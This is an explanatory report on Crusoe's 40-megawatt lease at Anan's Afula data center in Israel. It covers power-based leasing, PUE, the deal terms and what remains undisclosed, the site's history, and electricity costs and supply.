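# Crusoe's 40-megawatt data center lease in Afula, Israel

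## What does it mean to lease 40 megawatts of a data center?

In late April 2026, Crusoe, a US company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence, leased about 40 megawatts in a data center that the Israeli company Anan is building in Afula, in northern Israel. This was Crusoe's first AI infrastructure in the country. The deal valued Anan at about NIS 3 billion (roughly $1 billion), according to Globes' *Huge Crusoe Afula deal boosts Israel's data centers sector* (2026).

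A data center is a building that houses, powers and cools computers. The Israeli press often calls one a "server farm". A megawatt is a million watts, and a 40-megawatt lease lets the tenant use up to that much electrical power at any moment, along with the space and cooling that go with it. Office leases are measured in square meters, but this one is measured in megawatts because power is scarcer than floor space in an AI data center.

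### Why tenants rent power and not floor area

Most AI models train and run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which operators mount in racks, steel cabinets about the size of a tall refrigerator. Floor area is a poor guide to a data center's capacity because the power a rack draws varies widely between designs. *ANAN DATA CENTER*, a web page from Europe Israel, a property company that owns part of Anan, describes an early plan for Afula with 6,400 cabinets on a grid supply of 64 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit for electrical connections that is equal to or slightly larger than the usable megawatts. That is about 10 kilowatts per cabinet, including cooling. The rival developer Mega DC offers up to 1 megawatt per rack at its AI site in Masmiya, according to Data Center Map's *MDC-IL2*. Forty megawatts would supply about 4,000 cabinets at 10 kilowatts each, or 40 racks at 1 megawatt each.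 The 1-megawatt figure is a maximum, not a typical load, but even at well below it, a few rows of racks can use as much power as a whole hall once did.

The same building can also hold very different amounts of computing. At Tsor'a, a kibbutz near Beit Shemesh where Anan is building its other data center, the company planned to start with 16 megawatts and eventually reach 32 in the same 18,000 square meters, as Globes reported in *Mizrahi Tefahot lends Omer Adam's server farm co NIS 410m* (2024). For Afula, published floor areas range from 20,000 square meters on Europe Israel's page to about 40,000 in Globes. That difference would be alarming in an office lease, but it matters fairly little in a lease measured in megawatts.

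Construction costs also rise with power, because transformers, backup generators and chillers have to grow with the electrical load, while walls and roofs hardly do. When the AI company Nebius leased 80 megawatts at two Israeli sites, the construction budget was about $880 million, according to CTech's *Nebius signs major Israel data center deal*. That is $11 million per megawatt. Land prices have started to depend on power too. Globes described Israeli developers shifting from buying whatever land they could find to buying land beside a high-voltage line and a substation. Mega DC paid NIS 1 billion for a former tire factory in Hadera, where it expects to offer customers about 340 megawatts in a fairly small area.

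The megawatts limit how many processors the tenant can run. Globes cited estimates that Crusoe will install 12,000 Nvidia processors in its Afula space. Dividing 40 megawatts by 12,000 gives about 3.3 kilowatts per processor, which has to power the processor itself and its share of the memory, networking, other equipment and possibly cooling.

The amount of computing a megawatt can support varies. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Optimizing Energy Consumption in Data Centers* lists efficient chips and workload management software among the technologies that produce more computing from the same energy. Two tenants with 40 megawatts each could therefore have quite different amounts of computing to sell, depending on how old their processors are and how fully they use them.

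### IT load and total draw

Not all the electricity that enters a data center reaches the computers. Some of it runs the chillers, pumps and fans that carry away the heat, and some disappears as losses in the electrical equipment. The power that reaches the computers is the IT load. The total draw is everything the building takes from the grid. Engineers express the relation between them as power usage effectiveness (PUE):

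PUE = total draw ÷ IT load

A building with a PUE of 1.0 would use no power for cooling and lose none. CTech quoted an estimate that a 100-megawatt data center needs 130 to 150 megawatts of supply because of its cooling, which implies a PUE of 1.3 to 1.5. "100-megawatt data center" must mean the IT load here, though elsewhere it often means the total.

Anan's own figures for Tsor'a include both computing capacity and total draw. Globes reported that 10 of the first 16 megawatts there were to run the servers and 6 the cooling and other supporting equipment. Anan had an agreement with the Israel Electric Corporation for a supply of up to 16 megawatts, so that figure was the total draw, 1.6 times the computing capacity. Data Center Map's *Anan Tzora Data Center* lists a more efficient design target of 1.4 for this ratio, known as PUE, but the two figures need not conflict. Operators usually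 calculate PUE as an average over a year, while a grid connection has to cover demand on the hottest afternoon in August.

Neither Globes nor The Jerusalem Post made clear whether the 40 megawatts at Afula are IT load or total draw. The difference is large, as the table shows for three ratios of total draw to IT load: the design target of 1.3 in Data Center Map's *Anan Afula Data Center*, the 1.4 target for Tsor'a, and the 1.6 implied by the planned first stage at Tsor'a.

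| PUE | Total draw, if the 40 MW are IT load | IT load, if the 40 MW are total draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 52 MW | 31 MW |
| 1.4 | 56 MW | 29 MW |
| 1.6 | 64 MW | 25 MW |

Depending on the answer, Crusoe has rented room for somewhere between 25 and 40 megawatts of actual computers.

The evidence is mixed on whether the 40 megawatts are total draw or IT load. Anan's 16 megawatts at Tsor'a were total draw, and The Jerusalem Post earlier called Afula a "64-megawatt project", the same number as its 64 MVA grid supply. If the 40 megawatts were counted the same way, they are total draw too. But landlords who lease to AI companies often quote IT load. Polar, a European data center company that belongs to the group of Anan's co-owner Nessim-Sariel Gaon, does so for its site in southeast Norway. BeBeez reported that 12 megawatts of IT load were available there and thought the site was the likely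 location of Crusoe's Norwegian operation.

The early plan described a 64-megawatt connection. If that supply were divided in the proportion planned for Tsor'a, exactly 40 megawatts would be left for servers, which would fit a lease of 40 megawatts of IT load. The match may also be chance, since Globes gave a different history, in which the site began at 40 megawatts, grew to 80 and now aims for about 100. It remains unclear whether the lease refers to IT load, so any figure per megawatt or per processor at Afula is uncertain too.

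### Who supplies what

Turning grid power into a finished AI model involves three parties. One is the developer, which finds the land, obtains the grid connection, puts up the building and equips it with cooling and backup power. In Afula the developer is Anan. The Jerusalem Post reported that Anan will also operate the facility.

A tenant pays a developer largely for reliability. Data Center Map says the Afula design has "N+N redundancy", which means two complete sets of electrical equipment. Each can carry the full load alone, so the computers keep running if one set fails. The design duplicates the chillers in the same way. In a typical data center, batteries supply power for the first moments of a grid failure, until generators start.

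Crusoe, the tenant, buys the processors from Nvidia, connects them into clusters and adds the software customers need to use them. Globes counted rent and electricity as separate yearly costs for Crusoe. The rent pays for the capacity Anan keeps available, while the electricity bill depends on how much power Crusoe's machines use.

The final customer is typically a company that trains AI models or runs them for its own users. It pays to use Crusoe's machines over a network, so it doesn't need its own building or processors. Crusoe's new capacity in Israel is meant for AI labs and model developers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Nvidia 'AI factory' announced in Israel with 200,000 AI GPUs* (2026).

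Crusoe is what the industry calls a "neocloud", a company that buys AI processors in bulk, builds them into working clusters and rents out their use. CoreWeave and Nebius are larger examples. In Israel, neoclouds generally rent their buildings. Crusoe, Nebius and Highrise AI lease space from developers such as Anan, Mega Or (the parent of Mega DC) and Kardan and rent computing power to end clients, as Globes explained in *Nvidia to fuel massive AI infrastructure expansion in Israel* (2026). The exception is SDS, an Israeli company that builds its own data centers, runs its own AI cloud and deals directly with end clients.

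The split also divides the risk. A developer that builds without a tenant may be left with an empty data center, and Globes noted that many Israeli data centers are being built before their owners have secured a first customer. A signed lease moves much of that risk to the neocloud, which has to find enough paying users while its processors are still worth renting.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent out computing and are far bigger than any neocloud, but the main difference is what they sell. A neocloud sells little besides AI computing and the tools that go with it. The three larger companies sell storage, databases, ordinary computing and many other services to businesses of every kind, and they run their own consumer products on the same infrastructure.

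Ownership of the buildings is a less reliable way to tell the two groups apart. AWS's *Israel Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives efficiency figures for data centers that Amazon's cloud division operates itself, but Globes reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent data center space. The two groups compete but also do business with each other, and Globes names Microsoft among the clients of Nebius.

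### How large 40 megawatts is

The Afula lease is large by Israeli standards. Israel's data centers totaled only about 200 megawatts before Nebius and Crusoe arrived, according to Globes' *Crusoe to invest $10b in data centers in Israel* (2026), so the lease equals about a fifth of that capacity. CTech put the capacity connected to the grid at about 250 megawatts, which would make the lease 16% of it. These fractions are rough because neither outlet said whether its national figure measured IT load or total power draw. Crusoe has since leased considerably more capacity.

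Crusoe's 40 megawatts is small compared with Israel's total electricity demand, about a quarter of one percent of the 15,806 megawatts reached during a heat wave. That was a record at the time, Ynetnews reported in *Severe heat wave*. But unlike air conditioners, AI data centers draw power around the clock in every season, and they draw it all at a single point on the network.

The Afula lease is small next to the largest American sites. In Abilene, Texas, Crusoe has been developing a campus of eight buildings and 1.2 gigawatts (1,200 megawatts), according to Husch Blackwell, a law firm that advised the company on it. That is thirty times the Afula lease. The Abilene buildings average 150 megawatts, so 40 megawatts is a little over a quarter of one. Norton Rose Fulbright (2024) puts the first two buildings at 100 megawatts each, which is still two and a half times the Afula lease.

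Crusoe pays rent in Afula, but in Texas it is the developer and other companies are the tenants. It set up a $15 billion joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure to pay for the Texas campus.

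## What did Crusoe and Anan agree, and what remains undisclosed?

Crusoe and Anan signed the agreement on Sunday, April 26, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post. Anan will build and operate a 40-megawatt data center for Crusoe at its Afula site, with plans to expand later. Press reports from that week give few other terms and omit the length of the lease, the date Anan must hand over the space, and what happens if either side wants to end the agreement early. Both companies refused to discuss the numbers with Globes.

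### The terms as reported

Globes called the contract a lease. A second article in The Jerusalem Post described Anan as providing infrastructure for high-performance computing, in which many connected servers work on one task. Ynetnews' *Israel’s new gold rush* said Crusoe will use Anan's data center to operate an AI supercomputer. All three accounts fit the usual split between developer and tenant.

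Operating the site may be harder for Anan than building it. Anan had not finished either of its two data centers when it signed, so it had no record of running one. Data center service contracts carry penalties for downtime, and Shelly Landsmann, a founding partner of the data center company NED, told Ynetnews that real estate developers do not yet understand what it takes to meet those contracts. She has an interest in saying this because she competes with those developers. Anan can draw on some experience through co-owner Nessim-Sariel Gaon's company Polar, which has more than 150 megawatts of data centers in Europe, according to Globes' *US fund buying Anan Data Centers stake at NIS 1b valuation*. It is unclear whether Polar's engineers will help run Afula.

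The second Jerusalem Post article also mentions an option for "significant expansion". An option normally gives its holder a right to more space on terms the parties have already agreed, which would be worth more to Crusoe than the "plans to expand" in the paper's first article. Neither article gives the option's size, price or deadline. About 100 megawatts are planned for the whole site, so at most 60 remained after the first lease. Crusoe had taken another 40 by late June, but Globes did not say whether Crusoe used the option.

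The company statements that The Jerusalem Post quoted contain no capacity, sum or date. Anan called Crusoe a long-term strategic partner and described the deal as the first step toward "a global AI infrastructure platform from Israel to the world". Crusoe called Anan "our leading local partner" and said it was deepening its presence in Israel through expert teams. That wording did not rule out other partners, and in June Crusoe signed with Mega DC.

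### In what sense Crusoe "entered" Israel

The Afula site is Crusoe's first data center in Israel, but the company already had staff there when The Jerusalem Post wrote that it was landing in the country for the first time. Eight months earlier, Crusoe (2025) had announced that it was buying the Israeli company Atero and opening an office in Tel Aviv, its first in the Middle East. Alon Yariv and Omer Landau founded Atero in 2024 to write software that manages GPUs and their memory, so that these expensive processors spend less time waiting for data. Atero's engineers joined Crusoe, and Yariv now runs Crusoe's Israeli operations.

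This gave Crusoe a software team and a sales base in Israel, but no computing capacity there. By December 2025 it was negotiating to lease sites, according to Globes' *US server farm giant Crusoe eyes Israel*. It was mainly looking at sites of 100 megawatts or more where it could expand later, but Globes thought it might begin with a smaller area in an existing data center shared with other customers. The Afula lease partly fits both descriptions, since Crusoe started with 40 megawatts at a site planned for about 100. The building was still under construction, so the lease secured future capacity but nothing Crusoe could rent out right away.

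### How the plan grew

Years before Crusoe arrived, Anan's owners spent three years promoting the site's rezoning for a data center and then bought the land in late 2020, according to Globes' *Consortium to build underground data center in Afula*. One of the owners, the real estate developer Maor Melul, told Globes in 2026 that people had talked to them back then about four or perhaps eight megawatts.

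By April 2022 the plan had grown to 32 megawatts, according to Globes' *Omer Adam consortium plans third server farm*. The owners, who include the singer Omer Adam, were negotiating with cloud providers from China, India and the US. They hoped to finish the Afula data center by 2025 but had not started building because they had no customers. In October 2024 Globes gave the planned capacity as 64 megawatts and wrote that Anan's project at Tsor'a had been more successful because it was closer to power infrastructure. The figure for Afula was still 64 megawatts in November 2025. When Crusoe signed five months later, Anan put the expected total at 100 megawatts.

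Globes' other account, in which the site's capacity goes from 40 to 80 to about 100 megawatts, may describe the same two buildings. Europe Israel lists two data centers at Afula with a combined supply of 64 MVA, or about 32 megawatts each if they share it equally. If Anan then raised each to 40 megawatts, the total would be 80, and Crusoe's first lease would fill one building. No report confirms this, but it would explain why Ynetnews refers to a "40-megawatt data center" at a site planned for 100.

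Melul told Globes that "today we are talking about 200-300 megawatts". He was probably counting other projects, since Globes had reported in November that Anan was thought to be buying additional sites for about 300 megawatts. The best-supported figure for Afula alone is 100 megawatts, which The Jerusalem Post attributed to Anan. Globes gave roughly the same number.

### The building

Anan told The Jerusalem Post that the site would have redundant power systems, advanced cooling and generators. Data Center Map says the design follows Tier III and Tier IV standards, two grades on a common industry reliability scale. A Tier III data center can keep its computers running while any piece of power or cooling equipment is out of service for maintenance. A Tier IV data center can also keep them running if any one piece fails unexpectedly. Europe Israel claims only Tier III, so Tier IV is less certain.

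Data Center Map lists air handlers, which blow chilled air through the computer halls, with one spare unit. That design may have changed, because the entry still gives the 64 MVA supply of the earlier plan and newer AI data centers often bring liquid directly to the chips. Ynetnews lists direct liquid cooling among the features of NED's AI data center in Netanya. Anan will probably need something similar if Crusoe installs Nvidia's latest processors, though the term "advanced cooling" doesn't specify a method.

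The published descriptions also differ on the size of the building and the plot, and on whether the data center is underground. Another directory, Baxtel's *Anan*, still describes the 2021 underground project. A dunam, the usual Israeli unit of land, is 1,000 square meters, or about a quarter of an acre.

| Source | Floor area (square meters) | Plot | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globes, May 2021 | not given | 25 dunams | underground |
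| Europe Israel | 20,000 or 25,700 | not given | not given |
| Baxtel | 10,000, computer halls only | about 24 dunams | underground |
| Data Center Map | 30,000 | not given | "underground", but with three of four floors above ground |
| Globes, April 2026 | about 40,000 | 25 and 200 dunams | above ground |

The reported floor areas differ mostly because the plan grew. Europe Israel and Data Center Map describe the 64 MVA version, while Globes' figure of 40,000 square meters is for a later, larger one. Baxtel's figure covers only "white floor space", the part of a data center that holds the computers, so it is not comparable with the others.

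Globes gives two sizes for the plot in the same article. Melul bought 25 dunams, but the 100 megawatts are planned for a "200-dunam complex". A building of 40,000 square meters would fit on the smaller plot. Spread over four floors, it would cover 10,000 square meters, or 40% of the land. Power is the tighter constraint, because 100 megawatts on 25 dunams means 4 megawatts per dunam, about twice the density that Mega DC plans on its 180 dunams at Hadera. The owners may have added land as the project grew, or the larger figure may describe a wider industrial zone.

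Globes' 2026 account is the most reliable on whether the Afula data center is underground. It is recent, draws on an interview with Melul, and contrasts Afula, which is for commercial customers, with Tsor'a, which Anan is building partly underground for security customers. Data Center Map lists one basement level under three ordinary floors at Afula, which would fit that account well enough. The directories probably took the word "underground" from the original plan and never removed it.

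### What the companies said, what journalists estimated and what is missing

The table sorts the main claims about the April agreement by where they come from.

| Basis | Claims |
|---|---|
| Stated by the companies | The partnership; about 100 megawatts planned at Afula; redundant power, advanced cooling and generators |
| Estimated by journalists | The number and cost of the processors; yearly rent and electricity; construction cost; the value of Anan |
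| Not disclosed | Length of the lease; actual rent; delivery date; final customers; exit terms; penalties for outages; terms of the expansion option |

The 40-megawatt figure is probably the companies' own claim. The Jerusalem Post and Ynetnews both gave that number, and Ynetnews wrote that Anan itself had reported the agreement. However, the figure does not appear in either quoted statement, and Globes wrote "about 40".

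Some press reports present estimates as firmer than they are. Globes wrote that Crusoe "has committed to investing billions of dollars" in Afula over the next decade, but the sums are estimates, and Globes did not report how much of the spending the contract requires. The Jerusalem Post first called the agreement a "$1 billion deal", but its second article gave $1 billion as Anan's estimated value and put the contract itself at hundreds of millions.

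The ten-year horizon suggests how long the lease might be but does not confirm it. In June, Globes described Crusoe's planned investments across Israel as running for 10 to 15 years. A lease of about that length at Afula would be consistent with both articles. The difference between 10 and 15 years matters to Anan because it determines how much of the building's cost one tenant's rent can repay.

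The final customers are also unnamed. Press reports on the deal mention OpenAI and Oracle as companies that Crusoe serves elsewhere, but none connects either company to Afula. Crusoe may not have had a customer for the site when it signed the lease.

The exit terms would show who carries the risk if something goes wrong. Crusoe might be able to cancel if Anan finishes late or the grid connection falls short, or it might have to wait. The contract presumably also covers war. Crusoe told Globes that the parties signed during the war with Iran, and Ynetnews reported that Iranian drones had hit an Amazon data center in the Gulf in March, disrupting services for several days. If an attack closed the Afula site, the contract would determine whether Crusoe still owed rent.

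This degree of secrecy is partly because Anan, the landlord, is privately owned. It has published no account of Afula comparable to what Mega DC, whose parent company is publicly traded, reported in June about its own leases to Crusoe. Mega DC gave the capacity, delivery dates and expected revenue, and left out only the customer's name.

### Construction and the opening date

Anan's early schedules slipped by years. It had hoped to finish by 2025, but Europe Israel's page later listed a plan to start construction in the first quarter of that year. In November 2025, Globes reported excavation at Tsor'a but mentioned no work at Afula. By the time of the Crusoe deal, crews at Afula were working around the clock six days a week, according to The Jerusalem Post. That pace suggests urgency but gives little indication of how far construction had progressed.

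No later report describes the Afula data center as open. In June 2026, Ynetnews reported that Anan was still building both of its data centers, and in August, Data Center Map listed Afula as under construction. On November 30, The Jerusalem Post reported that Crusoe's Israeli capacity would come online in phases, but it did not mention Afula or give a date for that site.

Baxtel gives 2027 as the planned year, but that is weak evidence on its own because so much else in the entry is out of date. Globes' June report is a better guide. It forecast that Crusoe would have about 150 megawatts in Israel within two years, a total that must include all 80 megawatts at Afula as well as the 67.6 that Crusoe leased from Mega DC. If the forecast holds, Anan will have delivered all 80 megawatts by about the middle of 2028, and it could deliver the first 40 well before then.

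## Why did Crusoe choose Israel, and why Afula?

Crusoe came to Afula largely through people it already knew. Its landlord in Norway was also a partner in Anan, and the head of Crusoe's Israeli business was born in Afula. The site's main practical advantages were a nearby power line and construction that was already under way when Crusoe signed. Crusoe's other arguments, about climate and the price of electricity, are weaker, and it signed the lease during a war.

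### From oilfield gas to AI

Crusoe began in 2018 with a plan to use natural gas that oil producers were flaring, or burning at the well, because no pipeline was there to collect it. According to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, Crusoe placed small modular data centers at remote energy sites and used the gas to generate electricity for them. An early use of these data centers was bitcoin mining, in which computers earn new coins by doing the repetitive calculations that secure the currency's records. Mining suited oilfields because it needs a lot of power and little else.

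Crusoe moved into AI in steps. Its April 2022 funding round included plans for a high-performance computing cloud service, and two months later it bought Easter-Owens Electric to manufacture modular data centers itself, according to Baxtel's *Crusoe*. It later agreed to sell its bitcoin business to NYDIG, a bitcoin and power company. The sale included more than 270 megawatts of generating equipment, according to *NYDIG acquisition of Crusoe Energy’s bitcoin mining operations*, a notice from Davis Polk, the law firm that advised NYDIG.

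The Abilene campus in Texas made Crusoe a major AI company. Construction started in June 2024, and the first two buildings had power within a year, according to the research firm Sacra. Oracle is Crusoe's direct customer there, and OpenAI is Oracle's customer. Crusoe says OpenAI trained its Astra model at Abilene (Dina, 2026, *Crusoe raises $3.9bn and starts trucking data centres to spare power*).

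Investors valued Crusoe at $10 billion in October 2025, when it raised $1.4 billion, and at $30.9 billion in September 2026, when it raised $3.9 billion from backers including Nvidia. Crusoe signed the Afula lease between those rounds, in April 2026. Globes estimated that the company could spend $3 billion there over a decade, which is nearly a third of its October valuation and about a tenth of its September one.

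### Why Crusoe rents abroad

In the United States, Crusoe prefers to control as much as it can. It has ordered 29 gas turbines with more than a gigawatt of capacity, according to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a comparison of AI cloud companies. Its chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told investors and customers in September that the company's goal meant "controlling the infrastructure from electrons to tokens", the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. Even in Abilene, Crusoe's control is limited because it leases the land, as Norton Rose Fulbright noted.

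Crusoe has rented space from local developers in Iceland, Norway and Israel. In June 2025, it announced its first contract in Norway, for 12 megawatts at a hydropowered site owned by Polar (Crusoe, 2025). SemiAnalysis listed a planned expansion to 52 megawatts, and Crusoe reached that total in October 2026 when it rented a second, 40-megawatt building from Polar.

| Place | Landlord | Capacity leased by Crusoe |
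|---|---|---|
| Iceland | atNorth | 57 MW |
| Tørdal, Norway | Polar | 12 MW in June 2025, then 40 MW in October 2026 |
| Afula, Israel | Anan | 40 MW in April 2026, then 40 MW by late June 2026 |

In Afula, as in Norway, Crusoe signed a first lease and then made a larger commitment to the same landlord. It expanded after about two months in Afula, compared with sixteen in Norway.

Renting saves Crusoe the cost of the building. In Norway, Polar raised an €800 million bond in May 2026 to develop its data centers, according to Data Center Map's *PolarDC DRA01*. Globes cited market estimates of about $850 million for the 100 megawatts planned in Afula, so a 40-megawatt share would be about $340 million. Crusoe still has to pay for the processors, which cost far more. It has borrowed for leased sites before, including a $175 million credit facility that SemiAnalysis lists for the expansion in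 Iceland.

Renting can also save time, though mostly before construction starts. Crusoe signed its first Norwegian lease in June 2025, and the building opened in early 2026. Crusoe took about as long to get power to its first Abilene buildings after breaking ground. In Afula, renting saved more time in planning, since Anan's owners had been working on the site for more than eight years. A newcomer building its own data center would have had to find land, get permits and apply for a grid connection.

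Renting also reduces the risk of committing to more capacity than customers want, because a tenant can start with a smaller amount and add more when customers arrive. In July 2025, Crusoe and the energy infrastructure company Tallgrass announced a 1.8-gigawatt campus near Cheyenne, Wyoming. After failing to win customers including Google, Crusoe said it had "paused" the plan (Collins, 2026, *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data*). But a tenant usually owes rent even when its machines are idle, and at Afula the rent is a small part of what Crusoe stands to lose if customers don't come.

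In return, Crusoe gives up control and some of the profit. It depends on Anan to finish on time and keep the power and cooling running, and Anan keeps any rise in the property's value, which can be large. The owner of a large site with power can find a new customer when the first one drops out. Crusoe's planned expansion at Abilene was originally for OpenAI and Oracle, but Microsoft acquired it, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*. At Afula, Anan would be the one able to find a new customer once the lease ended.

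For smaller sites, Crusoe can now also use Spark, a modular data center that it builds in its own factories and trucks to places with spare power. It says this cuts on-site construction from years to weeks. Lochmiller said that serving an AI model to users takes far fewer chips than training one and that "you don't actually need an Abilene to do that". By the same reasoning, 40 megawatts in Afula is a sensible size for serving models. But even with Spark, Crusoe would still have needed land and a grid connection in Israel, and Anan already had these or was working on them.

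### How Crusoe got to Anan

Crusoe leased from Polar in Norway before it leased in Afula. Polar is the company of Anan's co-owner, Nessim-Sariel Gaon, and Globes wrote that Crusoe came to Anan through it. The Jerusalem Post reported that Polar started out in bitcoin mining in Scandinavia. Globes said Crusoe was leasing "several dozen megawatts" from Polar in Norway at the time, but that fits the planned expansion better than the original contract, which was for 12 megawatts.

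This gave Crusoe some experience with one of the people behind Anan, which mattered because Anan had never opened a data center. But the Norwegian building had been running for only a few months when Crusoe signed in Afula, and according to Baxtel, the property services company CBRE operates it. Polar's record there is therefore better evidence of its ability to deliver a building than to run one.

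Crusoe then bought Atero in August 2025. Atero was thirteen months old, had 25 employees and had raised $12 million, according to CTech's *Rising AI unicorn Crusoe buys one-year-old Israeli startup Atero in $150M deal*. Crusoe did not disclose the price, which CTech estimated at about $150 million in cash and stock, Globes at $150–200 million, and The Jerusalem Post at about $200 million. Even the lowest figure is $6 million per employee, so Crusoe must have valued the software and the team highly.

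Crusoe's announcement of the purchase discussed software, recruitment and customers in the region, but did not mention building or renting a data center in Israel. Yariv seems to have had a large part in that idea. Globes reported that he had worked since the acquisition to bring Crusoe's data centers to Israel, as part of a personal ambition to make the country an exporter of AI computing.

Afula is Yariv's hometown, and his grandfather was one of the city's founders. Maor Melul, the Anan co-owner who bought the land, is also from Afula. These ties may have helped the two sides trust each other. Yariv also looked beyond Afula, though, and within two months of the deal there, Crusoe had leased space from Mega DC in Haifa and near Rahat, in the south.

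Crusoe was also talking to the government while it looked for sites. In December 2025, Globes reported that Crusoe representatives had recently met with Evyatar Peretz, the deputy accountant general at the Finance Ministry. Officials were drafting rules on data centers for the Economic Arrangements Bill, which accompanies Israel's state budget. Crusoe described its US projects, urged the ministry to simplify licensing for data centers and the power plants they need, and asked for help with power infrastructure. The request about power plants suggests that Crusoe was at least considering using its American approach in Israel.

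The ministry's own proposal would speed up licensing only for data centers of 100 megawatts or more in either the northwest Negev or the area of Yokne'am and the Jezreel Valley, where Nvidia is building new facilities. Afula is in the Jezreel Valley, and Anan's plan for the site grew from 64 megawatts in November to 100, the proposed minimum, in April.

That could be a coincidence, because 100 is a round number and no report connects Anan's expansion to the bill. The proposal also probably came too late to matter for the first building. Faster licensing can't have been essential to Crusoe, since neither Haifa nor the site near Rahat is in the two favored areas. A simpler explanation is that Crusoe wanted sites where it could expand, and Afula had the space, a landlord Crusoe knew and a building on the way.

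### The land and the power around it

Melul bought 25 dunams on the edge of Afula for about NIS 80 million, or NIS 3.2 million per dunam. He told Globes that people questioned the purchase and said nobody could build a data center in such an area. Mega DC paid about NIS 5.6 million per dunam in Hadera in April 2026. The gap is wider per planned megawatt, at NIS 0.8 million in Afula and NIS 2.9 million in Hadera. The Afula figure would be higher if Anan had to buy more land to reach the planned 100 megawatts, but Melul bought before land near power lines became so expensive.

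Europe Israel reports that the site is in southern Afula, near Highway 6, the main north-south toll road. Baxtel puts it less than an hour from Tel Aviv and even closer to Haifa, which helps when engineers and spare parts have to arrive quickly. The distance from Tel Aviv hardly affects computing, since light crosses 100 kilometers of optical fiber in about half a millisecond.

Electricity was the main attraction. Melul knew that an overhead power line ran close to the land, and a shorter connection is generally cheaper and easier to build, though the grid must still have spare capacity and the developer needs approval to use it. The developer Nadav Balila also saw potential in the area, and in September 2026 he bought land for a 50-megawatt data center at Alon Tavor, an industrial zone just outside Afula. His partners are Doral Energy and Ampa. Globes' *Nadav Balila buys land for data center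 at Alon Tavor* (2026) described the site as well served by energy infrastructure.

Melul had also heard about a power project in the nearby Ta'anach area, which Globes called "Tralight" and expected to produce about 300 megawatts. Teralight, as the company is usually called in English, belongs to the financial group Menora Mivtachim. The project's two solar fields, Ta'anach 1 and Ta'anach 2, have a combined capacity of 257 megawatts, according to Globes' *Two private power providers sign major supply deals*.

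Those megawatts are not comparable with the 40 megawatts in Crusoe's lease. Solar capacity is what the panels can produce in strong sunlight, while an AI data center may draw close to its full power day and night. Ta'anach 1 has 150 megawatts of panels and should generate about 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, according to SolarQuarter's *Teralight Begins Commercial Operation Of 150 MW Ta’anach 1 Solar Project* (2025). Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is an average of only 35 megawatts:

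310,000 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 35 MW

The first field alone would therefore not quite cover a constant load of 40 megawatts. Ta'anach 2 was due to join the grid in the second half of 2026 with another 104 megawatts of panels. If it produces as much per megawatt as the first field, the two will average about 60 megawatts. Over a full year, that would cover Crusoe's first 40 megawatts and some extra power for cooling, but not the 80 megawatts it has now leased.

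The timing of the supply also matters. Ta'anach 2's batteries hold about 440 megawatt-hours, enough to run a 40-megawatt load for eleven hours if they served nothing else. They could cover much of a night, but not several cloudy winter days.

No published contract covers the sale of this electricity to Anan or Crusoe. Globes' *Teralight to sell Dalia Energies green electricity for NIS 2.2b* (2023) reported that Teralight had agreed to sell Dalia Energies everything Ta'anach 2 produced for 23 years. In 2025, Teralight announced that a unit of Doral would sell the field's power to business customers, presumably replacing the Dalia agreement. Anan or Crusoe could become one of those customers, but neither report mentions them.

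Even under such a contract, the solar fields would normally feed the grid and the data center would draw from it, with no private cable between them. The supplier would match the two amounts of electricity in its accounts. The fields may help Afula indirectly by adding generation near a large new consumer, but it would be an overstatement to call them the data center's power source.

### Climate and electricity prices

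Yariv gave Globes two further reasons for choosing the area. He said electricity was available in Israel at a reasonable price, and that temperatures in the Jezreel Valley were good for running GPUs, "not too cold, but not too hot either".

Climate is a weak reason to choose Afula. Weather matters to a data center mainly because it affects the cost of cooling the processors. Cold is seldom a problem, and it makes cooling cheaper at the data centers Crusoe rents in Norway and Iceland. But summer afternoons in the Jezreel Valley regularly pass 30°C, while standard industry guidance is to supply servers with air at 18 to 27°C. An air-cooled data center in Afula will therefore need its chillers for much of the summer. It can save energy on winter nights, and liquid cooling would make summer cooling easier because it can work with much warmer water.

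However, building in Afula rather than somewhere colder adds only a modest cost. If a colder site could reach a PUE of 1.2, compared with Afula's design target of 1.3, it would save 4 megawatts on 40 megawatts of IT load, or about $5 million a year using Globes' estimate of the electricity bill. Crusoe can accept that, as it accepts the heat in Texas. Afula's climate is acceptable for a data center, but it isn't a reason to build one there.

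The price of electricity matters more. Globes estimated that Crusoe would spend about $70 million a year on power in Afula. The implied price per kilowatt-hour depends on whether the 40 megawatts are the site's total draw or only its IT load.

| Meaning of 40 MW | Energy a year at full load | Implied price per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Total draw | 350 GWh | 20 cents |
| IT load, PUE 1.3 | 456 GWh | 15 cents |
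| IT load, PUE 1.6 | 561 GWh | 12.5 cents |

If the machines ran at less than full load for the same bill, the implied price would be even higher. Industrial customers in the United States paid about 8 cents on average in 2024, so Israeli electricity looks expensive by American standards if Globes' estimate is about right. *גם עומר אדם ועופר ינאי משקיעים* ("Omer Adam and Ofer Yanai are investing too"; Shahaf, 2026), an article in the Israeli outlet Ynet, listed cheap electricity, available land and extensive data networks among Israel's attractions for data centers. The Afula estimate doesn't support the claim that electricity is cheap.

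Cheap solar power nearby isn't enough to explain the choice either. Teralight expected Ta'anach 1 to earn about $16.6 million a year, according to pv magazine India's *Teralight switches on Israel’s largest solar plant* (2025). That works out to a little over 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for the producer, but a data center also has to pay for the grid and for power when the sun isn't shining.

The price of Israeli electricity is easier to defend as "reasonable" than as "cheap". At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, Crusoe's yearly bill would be roughly $25 million to $42 million lower. But Globes estimated that the processors would cost $1.75 billion or more, which is at least $350 million a year over five years. The extra cost of Israeli electricity would be about a tenth of that. Getting the processors running a year earlier could easily be worth more to Crusoe than several years of cheaper power.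 The Jerusalem Post similarly wrote that a global shortage of data centers and electricity made Afula valuable.

Yariv complained that the strong shekel had raised the price of electricity for AI computing, and exchange rates in the press are consistent with his claim. The dollar was worth about NIS 3.6 when pv magazine India converted Teralight's revenue in January 2025, and about NIS 3 when newspapers reported the Afula deal. An unchanged bill in shekels would have risen about 20% in dollars. Yariv wants the state to subsidize electricity for exported computing or let companies pay for it in dollars, which suggests he sees the current price as a handicap.

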